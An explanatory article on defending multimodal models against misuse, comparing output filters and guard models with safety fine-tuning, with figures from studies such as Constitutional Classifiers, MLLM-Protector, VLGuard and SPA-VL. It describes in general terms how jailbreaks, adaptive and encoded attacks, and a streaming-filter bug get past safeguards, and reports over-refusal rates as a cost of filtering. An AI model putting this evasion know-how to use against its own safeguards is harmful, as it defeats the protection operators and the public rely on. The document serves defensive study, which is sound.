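# Output filters and built-in alignment as defences against misuse of multimodal models

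## How multimodal models work and where a safeguard can act

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, most often text and images. A person can upload a photograph and ask about it, or type a description and get a picture back. People can also misuse such models, for example to obtain dangerous instructions or make abusive images. One defence is an output filter, a separate classifier that checks what the model has produced and blocks or replaces anything it classifies as harmful. Built-in alignment is safe behaviour that developers train into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A dynamic defence works while the model runs, changing case by case the prompt, the internal computation or the choice of words.

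How well each defence can work depends partly on where the model converts an image into something its language component can process, when a finished output exists, and who can access the parts in between.

### From photograph to answer

A vision-language model (VLM) reads images and text and answers in text. A typical one has an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The language model does the writing. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers called an embedding. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product of these steps:

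$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

To add a picture to that sequence, the image encoder cuts it into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. These lists aren't in the format the language model needs, so the projector, usually a small neural network, converts them. In Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, a two-layer network merges the features of each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, describes the patch vectors as going into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. Qwen2.5-VL uses patches 14 pixels wide, so a photograph of 560 by 560 pixels yields 1,600 patches and, after merging, 400 visual tokens.

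The order of training matters for safety. The Qwen Team started with a pretrained language model, trained only the projector on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all the parts together on about a trillion more. Models built this way may have received safety training only on text, and their representations of images can lie some distance from their representations of text (the modality gap).

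### From description to picture

In an image generator, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a denoising network produces a compressed image under their guidance, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. Most current generators are diffusion models. During training, the developers take a real image and add random noise in many small steps. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, each step is

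$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t \mathbf{I}\right)$$

where $\beta_t$ sets how much noise step $t$ adds. The network learns to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and lets the network remove it bit by bit. Many newer generators use a related method, flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction of travel from noise to image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies one such model in two versions, one that takes many steps and one that takes only a few.

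All this usually happens on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, because working on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. Qwen-Image, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction and keeps 16 numbers per position, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes about 262,000 numbers instead of 3.1 million. Its text encoder is a VLM with 7 billion parameters (weights), and its denoising network has 20 billion. The decoder has only 73 million, well under one per cent of the total. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a decoder that stays frozen and maps the finished latent back to pixels. This conversion is all the decoder does at generation time, but there is no picture to look at until it has run.

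Some systems use another model to rewrite the user's prompt before it is encoded. The generator in *Lens* (2026) has a "Reasoner" that turns a vague request into a detailed prompt, and its developers can replace that component without retraining the rest. The text that reaches the encoder may therefore differ from what the user typed, so an operator who checks prompts has to decide which version to check.

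### Models that read and produce both

Unified models take in and produce both text and images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them by how they generate images. Some, such as Chameleon, turn images into tokens and predict them one after another, as they do with words. Others, such as BAGEL, run text and images through one network but produce the image by diffusion. In a third group, a VLM processes the request and passes its internal states to a separate diffusion network. Qwen-Image also appears in this group, so the border between unified models and image generators is not sharp. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) adds models that produce both text and images by denoising.

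These differences affect where a safeguard can act. A defence that adjusts token probabilities could in principle act on Chameleon's pictures, but not on pictures generated by diffusion. How a model takes in data matters too. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "mid-fusion" models, where separate encoders feed a shared network, from "early-fusion" models, which map every kind of data directly into one shared space. An early-fusion model therefore has no separate image encoder for a safeguard to protect.

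### The attacker

Misuse here means that the user wants the harmful output. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) treats as a separate family the attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or an image to make the model work against its user. A user whose plain request fails may try a jailbreak, an input designed to make the model produce what its safeguards should prevent.

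Such a user's options depend on their access to the model. Someone with access only to the service (a black-box attacker) can send inputs and see the outputs. Someone with the weights (a white-box attacker) can also inspect every internal number, retrain the model, and run it on their own computer without the developer's output filter. Grey-box access falls in between, for instance when a closed system uses an image encoder that anyone can download. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 mix these assumptions. The categories overlap in practice, since an attack developed on an open model sometimes works on a closed one.

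### One request, five places to intervene

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, divide the path through a model into four levels: input, encoder, generator and output. They classify defences that alter the choice of tokens as output-level. Treating these defences separately is more useful, because they act before any output exists and need access that an outside filter does not.

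Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a houseplant with yellow leaves, asks what is wrong with the plant, and asks for a picture of it in good health. The service uses a VLM to answer the question and an image generator to make the picture.

**Input.** Before either model runs, the operator can check the text against a blocklist, as commercial image services do, or pass both the photograph and the text to a guard model, which is trained to classify content as allowed or disallowed. The operator can also add a safety instruction to the input. A defence called AdaShield picks a suitable instruction from a pool and places it before the user's text.

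The **encoder** turns the photograph and the prompt into lists of numbers. Latent Guard compares the encoded prompt with encodings of forbidden concepts. Safe-CLIP trains the encoder further so that it doesn't accurately convey harmful content to the rest of the system.

**Generator.** The language model processes the question together with the visual tokens, while the denoising network works on the new picture. Built-in alignment is in the weights of these networks. For example, developers fine-tune VLMs on VLGuard, a set of harmful and harmless images with matching instructions. Dynamic defences can also act on these networks, without retraining them. InferAligner shifts the model's activations (its internal numbers while it runs) when a gate detects harmful intent, and SLD pushes the denoising away from unsafe content at each step.

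At the decoding stage, the language model has computed probabilities for the next token of its diagnosis. CoCA computes these probabilities with and without a safety instruction and uses the difference to adjust the choice of each token.

A safeguard can act on the finished output, which in the houseplant example is a paragraph about overwatering and a picture of a green plant. MLLM-Protector runs a small harm detector over the text and, if the detector flags it, has a second model rewrite the answer. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, comes with a safety checker that examines the finished picture. Neither check should flag the houseplant output.

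An output filter works "post-decoding", and decoding means different things for text and images. For text, it means choosing tokens, so the filter acts once the answer is complete. If the service displays words as they appear, the user has read most of the answer by then, unless the operator holds it back or checks it in pieces. For a diffusion image, decoding means turning the latent into pixels, so the filter acts on the finished image. In both cases the filter examines what the user would receive, either alone or together with the request. A filter that examines both is an exchange classifier.

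The five categories overlap. ECSO, for example, has the VLM describe a suspicious image in words and then answer again without the image. Liu and colleagues place this defence at the output level, while *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 13 attacks and 15 defences, classes it as input pre-processing. Both classifications are defensible, since ECSO reacts to a first answer by changing the input for a second one.

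### How much of the model a safeguard needs

Jia and colleagues draw a simpler line, between off-model defences, which treat the model as a closed box, and on-model defences, which reach inside it. If $M$ is the model, $T$ the text and $I$ the image, an output filter $D_{out}$ gives

$$y_{final} = D_{out}(M(T, I))$$

That formula does not depend on how $M$ works, so such a safeguard is model-agnostic, meaning it needs only inputs and outputs, not weights or internal states. However, some safeguards are more model-agnostic than others.

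| What the safeguard needs | Examples | Who can add it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or outputs of a single run | Blocklists, MLLM-Protector | Anyone who stands between user and model |
| Inputs and outputs of several runs | JailGuard, ECSO | The same people, if they can pay for extra runs |
| Token probabilities, and control over the choice of token | CoCA | Whoever runs the decoding software |
| Internal activations | InferAligner, HiddenDetect | Whoever runs the weights, with new settings for each model |
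| New weights | VLGuard, Safe-CLIP | Whoever can retrain the model |

Even the top row has limits. A text classifier can't read pictures, and a filter trained on short English answers may do badly on long ones in another language. Such filters will run with any model, but they won't necessarily work equally well with all of them.

### Measuring success and failure

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that yield a harmful output, as scored by a specified judge. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15%. The rate per attempt can be much lower than the rate per attacker, because attackers can retry. At 5% per attempt, someone with 20 independent tries has a 64% chance of at least one success.

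A measured attack success rate depends on how answers are judged as well as how they are counted. Some researchers search answers for stock refusal phrases, while others use trained classifiers or large language models. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave unified models thousands of risky scenarios and averaged the verdicts of three AI judges, whose severity scores agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample. GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 26.4% when asked to make an image from text and 6.2% when asked to answer text with text. However, the image and text scenarios had different harmful targets, and part of the gap may come from this difference. These rates describe the whole service, and the benchmark distinguishes refusals by the system around a commercial model from refusals by the model itself.

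A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe, either. Show-o, an older open model, scored 0.0% when asked about images, but it almost never refused. Its average was 1.00 on the severity scale that Lee and colleagues use, where a refusal counts as 0 and a harmless answer as 1. Its answers may have been harmless only because it couldn't follow the requests.

Safeguards also fail by stopping harmless requests. A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it blocks. If it blocks 20 out of 1,000, the rate is 2%. Over-refusal is the same kind of error made by the model itself, when it declines harmless requests. If it declines 40 out of 500, the over-refusal rate is 8%. A user whose harmless request is stopped may not be able to tell whether the filter or the model stopped it.

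In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs attempts to beat the particular defence in place. In an invented example, a filter lets through 4 of 200 attempts from an old collection, a success rate of 2%. An attacker who knows about the filter then designs 200 new attempts to get around it, and 90 succeed, a rate of 45%. An operator could learn very little from the 2% about what that attacker can do.

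## The case for a filter outside the model

Advocates of output filters build most of their case on the filter's independence from the model, since it needs only the finished output. A company that runs six models can put the same filter behind all of them and keep the filter when it replaces a model. If its staff find a gap, they can retrain a small classifier without changing the large models. They can also test the filter separately by running it on labelled outputs and counting its mistakes. An attacker who gets a harmful answer out of the model still has to get it past the filter.

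Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *MLLM-Protector* that images vary so much that no training set can cover all those that might draw a harmful answer from a VLM. The answer, however, is text, and recognising a harmful answer is easier than writing a good one, so a small model can check it. They also point out that rules differ between services. Advice about sex may be appropriate on a medical site but not on one for children, and a filter lets each operator apply its own standard to the same model.

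*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, argues for a second system by comparing layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice may sit behind a solid part of the next. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 20% of attempts and a filter misses 10% of harmful answers. Then 2% of attempts succeed, provided the two failures are unrelated. If the disguises that work on the model also tend to work on the filter, more than 2% will succeed.

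### From score to decision

The main component of most filters is a classifier that scores each output, for example between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the output is more likely to be harmful. Many of these classifiers are adapted language models. Pi and colleagues replaced the last layer of a language model, which normally produces a probability for every possible next token, with one that produces a single number.

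The filter then compares the score with a threshold the operator chose. If the score is below the threshold, the user receives the output. Otherwise the filter either blocks the output and shows a standard refusal, or passes it to another model for rewriting. The following scores are invented.

| Output | Harmful? | Score | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
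| Bread recipe | No | 0.02 | Release | Release | Release |
| School lesson on acids | No | 0.10 | Release | Release | Release |
| First aid for a chemical burn | No | 0.45 | Block (false alarm) | Release | Release |
| History of a nerve-gas attack | No | 0.71 | Block (false alarm) | Block (false alarm) | Release |
| Weapon instructions in veiled wording | Yes | 0.35 | Block | Release (miss) | Release (miss) |
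| Letter meant to defraud a pensioner | Yes | 0.62 | Block | Block | Release (miss) |
| Weapon instructions, stated openly | Yes | 0.95 | Block | Block | Block |

At a threshold of 0.25, the filter catches all three harmful outputs but also blocks two of the four harmless ones. At 0.80, it blocks no harmless outputs but misses two of the harmful ones. No threshold sorts every output correctly, because the history lesson scores higher than the veiled instructions, and only a better classifier could fix that.

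Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged outputs that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

At a threshold of 0.50, the hypothetical filter flags two of the three harmful outputs and one harmless one, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 67%. Its F1 is 75% at a threshold of 0.25 and 50% at 0.80.

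An operator may care much more about one kind of error than the other, and F1 doesn't reflect that. Sharma and colleagues instead set limits on false positives and looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On one collection of real multi-turn conversations, for example, they let their filters raise the false-positive rate by at most half a percentage point.

### Scoring an answer as it is written

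A streaming classifier lets a service check an answer while displaying it. The classifier produces a new score after every token, and the service stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

Sharma and colleagues trained their streaming classifier to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the complete answer would be harmful. They minimised this loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

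$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The first term trains the classifier to keep predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets this term's weight. The second term penalises the classifier after each token according to how far its prediction, based on the answer so far, is from $y$.

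When the filter is in use, stopping an answer is final, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far. Sharma and colleagues wanted training to match this, but training only on this running maximum can be unstable. They therefore started with the separate score at each token and gradually shifted to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

A streaming classifier can flag an answer after the user has already received harmful text. Sharma and colleagues measured how often this happens using 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, of which their system blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer caught by the output classifier at the point where the classifier's score crossed the threshold, then had a language model judge the part a user would have read. That part was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts. In a separate test by outside attackers, an error in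 the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One report appeared to show a completely successful attack until the researchers found this error.

### An early filter for answers about images

MLLM-Protector, from early 2024, uses a harm detector with 3 billion parameters that receives only the VLM's answer. A 7-billion-parameter "detoxifier" rewrites flagged answers, using both the answer and the user's text. Pi and colleagues wanted the replacement to stay close to the question, because a fixed refusal can be jarring mid-conversation. They trained both models partly on questions that ChatGPT had written, each with a safe and a harmful answer. The detector's training data also included ordinary conversations about images, labelled harmless.

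They tested the system with LLaVA, an open VLM, on six kinds of harmful request from the benchmark MM-SafetyBench. The average attack success rate against the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA fell from 38.0% to 8.1%. With one type of image, the success rate for illegal activity fell from 77.3% to zero, but the rate for pornography fell only from 53.2% to 42.2%.

Pi and colleagues also compared the filter with safety fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned LLaVA on about 60,000 pairs of images and text, its accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about pictures, fell from 62.0% to 49.2%. With the filter, accuracy was 60.8%. This supports the claim that a filter leaves a model's abilities largely intact, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general because they tried only one recipe.

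On held-out conversations about images, the detector correctly classified 99.9% of harmful answers but only 84.9% of harmless ones, so it would have sent roughly one harmless answer in seven for rewriting. A detector with 0.12 billion parameters came close, at 98.2% and 81.6%, which fits the argument that checking needs only a small model. On SafeRLHF, a collection of text conversations, the larger detector was more prone to misses than to false alarms. It caught 82.0% of the harmful answers and correctly passed 88.4% of the harmless ones.

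A later revision of *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) compares MLLM-Protector with a much simpler defence, a safety instruction added to LLaVA's prompt. Averaged over eight kinds of request, the attack success rate was 61.3% with no defence, 13.5% with MLLM-Protector and 8.5% with the instruction. The filter did better on illegal activity and political lobbying, the two tied on hate speech, and the instruction did better on the other five. The paper concludes that a model should be able to recognise malicious requests itself and that the best defence activates this ability. The result doesn't rule out using both defences, but the paper gives no figure for the combination.

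### From fixed categories to written policies

MLLM-Protector's detector gives a single verdict on an answer. Guard models can classify requests as well as answers, and some also process the images. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, which Meta fine-tuned from the VLM Llama 3.2-Vision. The model classifies prompts that combine text and images, and the text answers to them, using a standard list of hazard categories from the industry group MLCommons. Its 2025 successor, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters.

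Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, extended guard models to video and audio. Their model comes in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It takes in a request together with the answer, which makes it an exchange classifier, and writes out a short chain of reasoning before giving a verdict on each. The training had two stages:

1. Zhu and colleagues collected 181,000 examples from existing safety datasets. Larger models wrote reasoning that led to the known labels, and the guard learned to imitate it.
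2. They then picked the examples on which the guard was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a higher reward more likely. Each correct verdict earned half a point. If both verdicts were correct, the guard lost some of its reward for overlong reasoning.

The second stage cut the average length of the 7-billion-parameter version's output from 280 tokens to 177, and accuracy rose slightly.

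That version averaged an F1 score of 86.4% on requests and 72.9% on answers, and the score on answers is the relevant one for an output filter. On requests with images, it scored 92.4% and Llama Guard 4 scored 38.8%, but four of the five image benchmarks had also supplied training data for GuardReasoner-Omni. On answers to requests with images, it scored 70.6% and Llama Guard 4 scored 42.7%, on a single benchmark, SPA-VL.

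Scores like these depend considerably on who measures them. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on answers from SPA-VL while evaluating one of their own. They obtained 59.8% for GuardReasoner-Omni and 71.3% for its predecessor, GuardReasoner-VL, whereas Zhu and colleagues had reported 70.6% and 63.4%, which reverses the ranking. Differences in the sample or the instructions might explain this. A ten-point gap between guards from different papers may therefore mean very little.

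The other problem with a fixed list of categories is that operators disagree about what belongs on it. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give the example of material that suits a tool for cybersecurity research and could do serious harm on a mental-health platform. Their guard, which has 3 billion parameters, doesn't use a fixed list. The operator writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and supplies it with the text, the image or both. The guard computes a raw score $z$ for each of the two possible answers, and the filter converts these into a score between 0 and 1:

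$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The default threshold is 0.5. To change the policy, the operator rewrites the question, with no need to retrain the guard.

This works only if the guard answers the specific question it was given. A classifier that responds to anything dangerous would answer "yes" to a question about kidnapping when the text describes a beating. Calvi and colleagues therefore paired the same text with different questions during training. For a violent passage, the correct answer is "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to a question about a neighbouring category. They used about 54.1 million examples, of which 4.5 million included images.

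To test Shieldstral on unfamiliar policies, the researchers drew up a separate set of categories and had other language models write the test passages. Shieldstral's F1 score was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter guard that reasons before it answers. In a related validation test, training only on public datasets gave Shieldstral much of its ability to follow a new policy, with a score of 61.1%, and adding the specially written pairs raised this to 84.4%.

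On existing benchmarks, Shieldstral averaged 84.9% for text and 83.8% for images. The next-best guard scored 77.6% for images. The image benchmarks mainly test whether an image or a request is acceptable, and the test of unfamiliar policies used only text, so it is still unclear how well Shieldstral applies a newly written policy to images.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the case for filters. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. They were concerned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone without training would need correct answers at many successive steps to build such a weapon, so a safeguard that spoils some answers could do a lot of good.

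Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps. Suppose a person completes each step with a probability of 95% when the model helps freely, and 77% when the filters degrade some of its answers. The chance of completing all 50 then falls from about 8% to about two in a million. The calculation, which they present only as an illustration, treats the steps as independent and ignores that people can notice a mistake and ask again.

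The developers begin with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the filters should block and what they should allow. One version forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples to make them more varied. To cover a new danger, the developers change the list and generate new training data. In one experiment, including examples of permitted content improved detection by more than 40% when false alarms were held to a fixed limit.

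One classifier checks the user's input, and a streaming classifier checks the output. Neither sees the text the other checks, so the output classifier could miss an encoded answer, which may look meaningless without the request that set up the code. The developers therefore also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws, to attack a prototype that guarded the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimate that 183 took an active part, for about 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,200 to 7,400). Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions they got answered. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from an unguarded model.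 Participants had a description of the system, and after a first submission they learned which answers had counted and could try again.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even across several reports. So the prototype leaked some harmful information but did not fail completely. It was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

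Sharma and colleagues afterwards ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts through different configurations. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for the safety-trained model. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The first two figures are low partly because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get around the filters. The comparison still suggests that the classifiers provided most of the protection, and that the input classifier contributed most of that. It therefore supports filters in general more strongly than output filters.

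Sharma and colleagues then built a second, more usable system with smaller classifiers and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. In an automated test on jailbreak attempts it hadn't been trained on, it blocked over 95%, while the model alone blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They estimate that it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, it wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, so chemists would notice it much more than other users.

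The evidence on robustness and the evidence on added refusals come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The version that added few refusals was tested only with automated attacks in this study.

### Evidence on image inputs

The tests of Constitutional Classifiers concerned text. Some participants tried attacks that used images, but Sharma and colleagues give no separate result for them.

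He and colleagues tested this more directly. They had one VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, answer the requests in several benchmarks and passed its answers through different guards. The table shows the attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench, where requests come with images, and on HarmBench, which uses text. Their own guard, JudiAct, can release an answer, have it revised with a warning, ask the user for more information or refuse.

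| Filter on the answers | MM-SafetyBench (images and text) | HarmBench (text) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 14.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 38.3% | 4.4% |
| Shieldstral | 39.0% | 1.9% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni (7 billion parameters) | 30.6% | 0.9% |
| JudiAct | 29.6% | 0.9% |

Every guard removed most of the harmful answers on the text benchmark. On the image benchmark, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral removed hardly any, and the other two guards removed about a quarter. GuardReasoner-Omni reduced harmful answers but also lowered the average score on four benchmarks that test whether a system is safe and gives suitable help, from 67.2% without a guard to 61.5%.

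Images may be only part of the reason for the gap. For example, MM-SafetyBench counts political lobbying as harmful, but a guard's default policy may allow it. The two benchmarks also used different judges. MLLM-Protector did far better on six of MM-SafetyBench's categories in 2024, but it was guarding LLaVA, an older model that complied with many obviously harmful requests. Qwen3-VL may refuse more of those requests itself, leaving the filter with answers whose harm is harder to recognise.

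## The case for alignment inside the model

An output filter often judges an answer with less information than the model had when writing it. Before answering, a VLM has processed the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, the question and the picture, and advocates of built-in alignment want to use all of that context. They also point out that a model can decline one part of a request and answer the rest. If a user uploads a photograph of a prescription and asks what the drug does and how to forge the doctor's signature, a well-trained model can explain the drug and refuse to help with the forgery. A filter that can only block would withhold the whole answer.

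Built-in alignment also needs no second system. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that many filters rely on general-purpose models not designed to recognise harmful content, so their verdicts can be inaccurate. Finally, the safety training is in the weights, so every copy of the model includes it. A clinic that downloads an open VLM and runs it offline has no filter unless it installs one, but it gets whatever safe behaviour the developer trained in, unless someone has removed it by further fine-tuning.

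Some of these advantages are matters of degree, since an exchange classifier also sees the request and a guard such as JudiAct can ask for a revision instead of blocking. The more important question is whether training can make a model behave safely when the danger comes through an image.

### Learning from example answers

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model requests with good answers and train it to reproduce those answers. If $I_j$ is an image, $q_j$ a question and $y_j$ the answer the developers want, the loss is

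$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid I_j, q_j)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss is large when the model gives the wanted answer a low probability. If the next token of a refusal has a probability of 20%, it adds 1.61 to the loss, and if training raises the probability to 90%, it adds only 0.11. The formula is the same for safety training as for any other supervised training. Only the examples differ.

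Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) introduced VLGuard in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* and describe it as the first public set of such examples for VLMs. Its training set has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, such as hateful memes and deceptive advertisements. GPT-4V, a commercial VLM, wrote the questions and answers. Each harmful image has one instruction and a refusal that explains the problem, while each harmless image has two instructions, one acceptable and one not. For a picture of a woman watching a musician, for example, the acceptable question is about her facial expression, and the unacceptable one asks for personal details about the people in it. Because both questions use the same picture, the model can't get both right by judging the picture alone.

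Zong and colleagues used the roughly 3,000 examples in two ways. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they took a finished VLM and trained it further on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples. Training the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA this way took less than an hour on two data-centre GPUs. In mixed fine-tuning, they added VLGuard to the data developers use to turn a language model into a VLM. VLGuard made up only 0.3% of LLaVA's data at that stage.

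After post-hoc fine-tuning, the share of harmful instructions about harmless images that LLaVA answered fell from 87.5% to 0.9%. For instructions about harmful images, the share fell from 72.6% to 0.2%. On FigStep, a set of jailbreak attempts that exploit weak safety on images, the attack success rate fell from 90.4% to zero. Zong and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which could make a model trained to use such phrases look safer than it is. However, judging the FigStep answers with the guard model Llama Guard gave similar results.

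The fine-tuning did little damage to the model's abilities. With mixed fine-tuning, LLaVA averaged 62.6% on two tests of questions about pictures, compared with 61.4% for the original. MLLM-Protector, by contrast, reported a 13-point fall in accuracy when LLaVA was fine-tuned for safety, so the damage evidently depends on how the fine-tuning is done. Including ordinary examples, for instance, made the model more willing to answer harmless text questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. It answered 80.8% of these with the ordinary examples and only 41.6% without them, while the original model answered 91.2%.

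Zong and colleagues also tried a text-only safety dataset in place of VLGuard. It stopped all attacks that used plain harmful text, but the model still complied with 87.0% of FigStep attempts. For this model at least, safety examples did little to prevent attacks through images unless they included images themselves.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples of what to say but none of what to avoid. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other, and trains the model to favour the better one.

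In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 100,788 such pairs, covering 53 kinds of harm. They took images from a large public collection and had Google's Gemini models write the questions. Twelve VLMs, some much safer than others, supplied the answers. For each question, the researchers picked two answers from models with different safety records and asked GPT-4V which was better, considering both harmlessness and helpfulness. They then asked again with the answers in reverse order, and kept the pair only if the verdict was the same.

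Preferred answers in the training set are not always safe. A separate classifier judged 11.7% of them unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

The researchers trained LLaVA on these pairs with two methods. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people or other judges prefer, then use its scores for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a request $x$, here an image and a question, with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

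$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to the same answer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to the original.

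As an invented example, suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague with her birthday cake and asks for a caption that humiliates her for her age. The rejected answer is a cruel caption. The preferred answer declines to humiliate her and offers a friendly joke about the number of candles. The natural logarithms of the two probabilities might change like this:

| Answer | Original model | After some training | Change |
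|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly joke (preferred) | −60 | −55 | +5 |
| Cruel caption (rejected) | −50 | −58 | −8 |

When training starts, the model is identical to the original, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.69. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, the loss after training is $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times (5+8))$, or 0.24. The original model strongly favoured the cruel caption, and the trained model favours the joke. The loss depends on how far the two probabilities have moved, so training can reduce it by making the good answer more likely, the bad answer less likely, or both.

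The average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 20.5% to 0.6% after DPO and was 0.45% after PPO. On a text helpfulness scale, DPO models trained on about 90,000 pairs scored 70 and those trained on about 100 pairs scored 51, so more safety data didn't make the answers less useful by this measure.

The quantity and variety of data mattered a great deal. With about 1,000 pairs, DPO hardly changed LLaVA's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench, which was still 18.8%. The rate fell to 4.5% with 5,000 pairs and 0.6% with 30,000, but 90,000 pairs did not lower it further. Zhang and colleagues also compared sets of about 10,000 pairs from different groups of models. A simple text jailbreak succeeded 65.4% of the time when all the answers came from the three safest models, and 6.5% of the time when they came from all twelve. A model apparently learns more about harmful answers if some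 of its training pairs contain them.

Zhang and colleagues trained the language model either alone or together with the projector, which connects the image encoder to the language model. Including the projector made almost no difference to text attacks, but it lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 1.6% to 0.6%. They suggest that the projector helps the model detect harmful content in images, but a difference of one percentage point is too small to settle whether it does.

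As with guard models, scores from different teams are hard to compare, so these figures are not a basis for ranking VLGuard against SPA-VL. On AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful text requests, for example, Zong and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 6.5% for the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, while Zhang and colleagues measured 98.1%.

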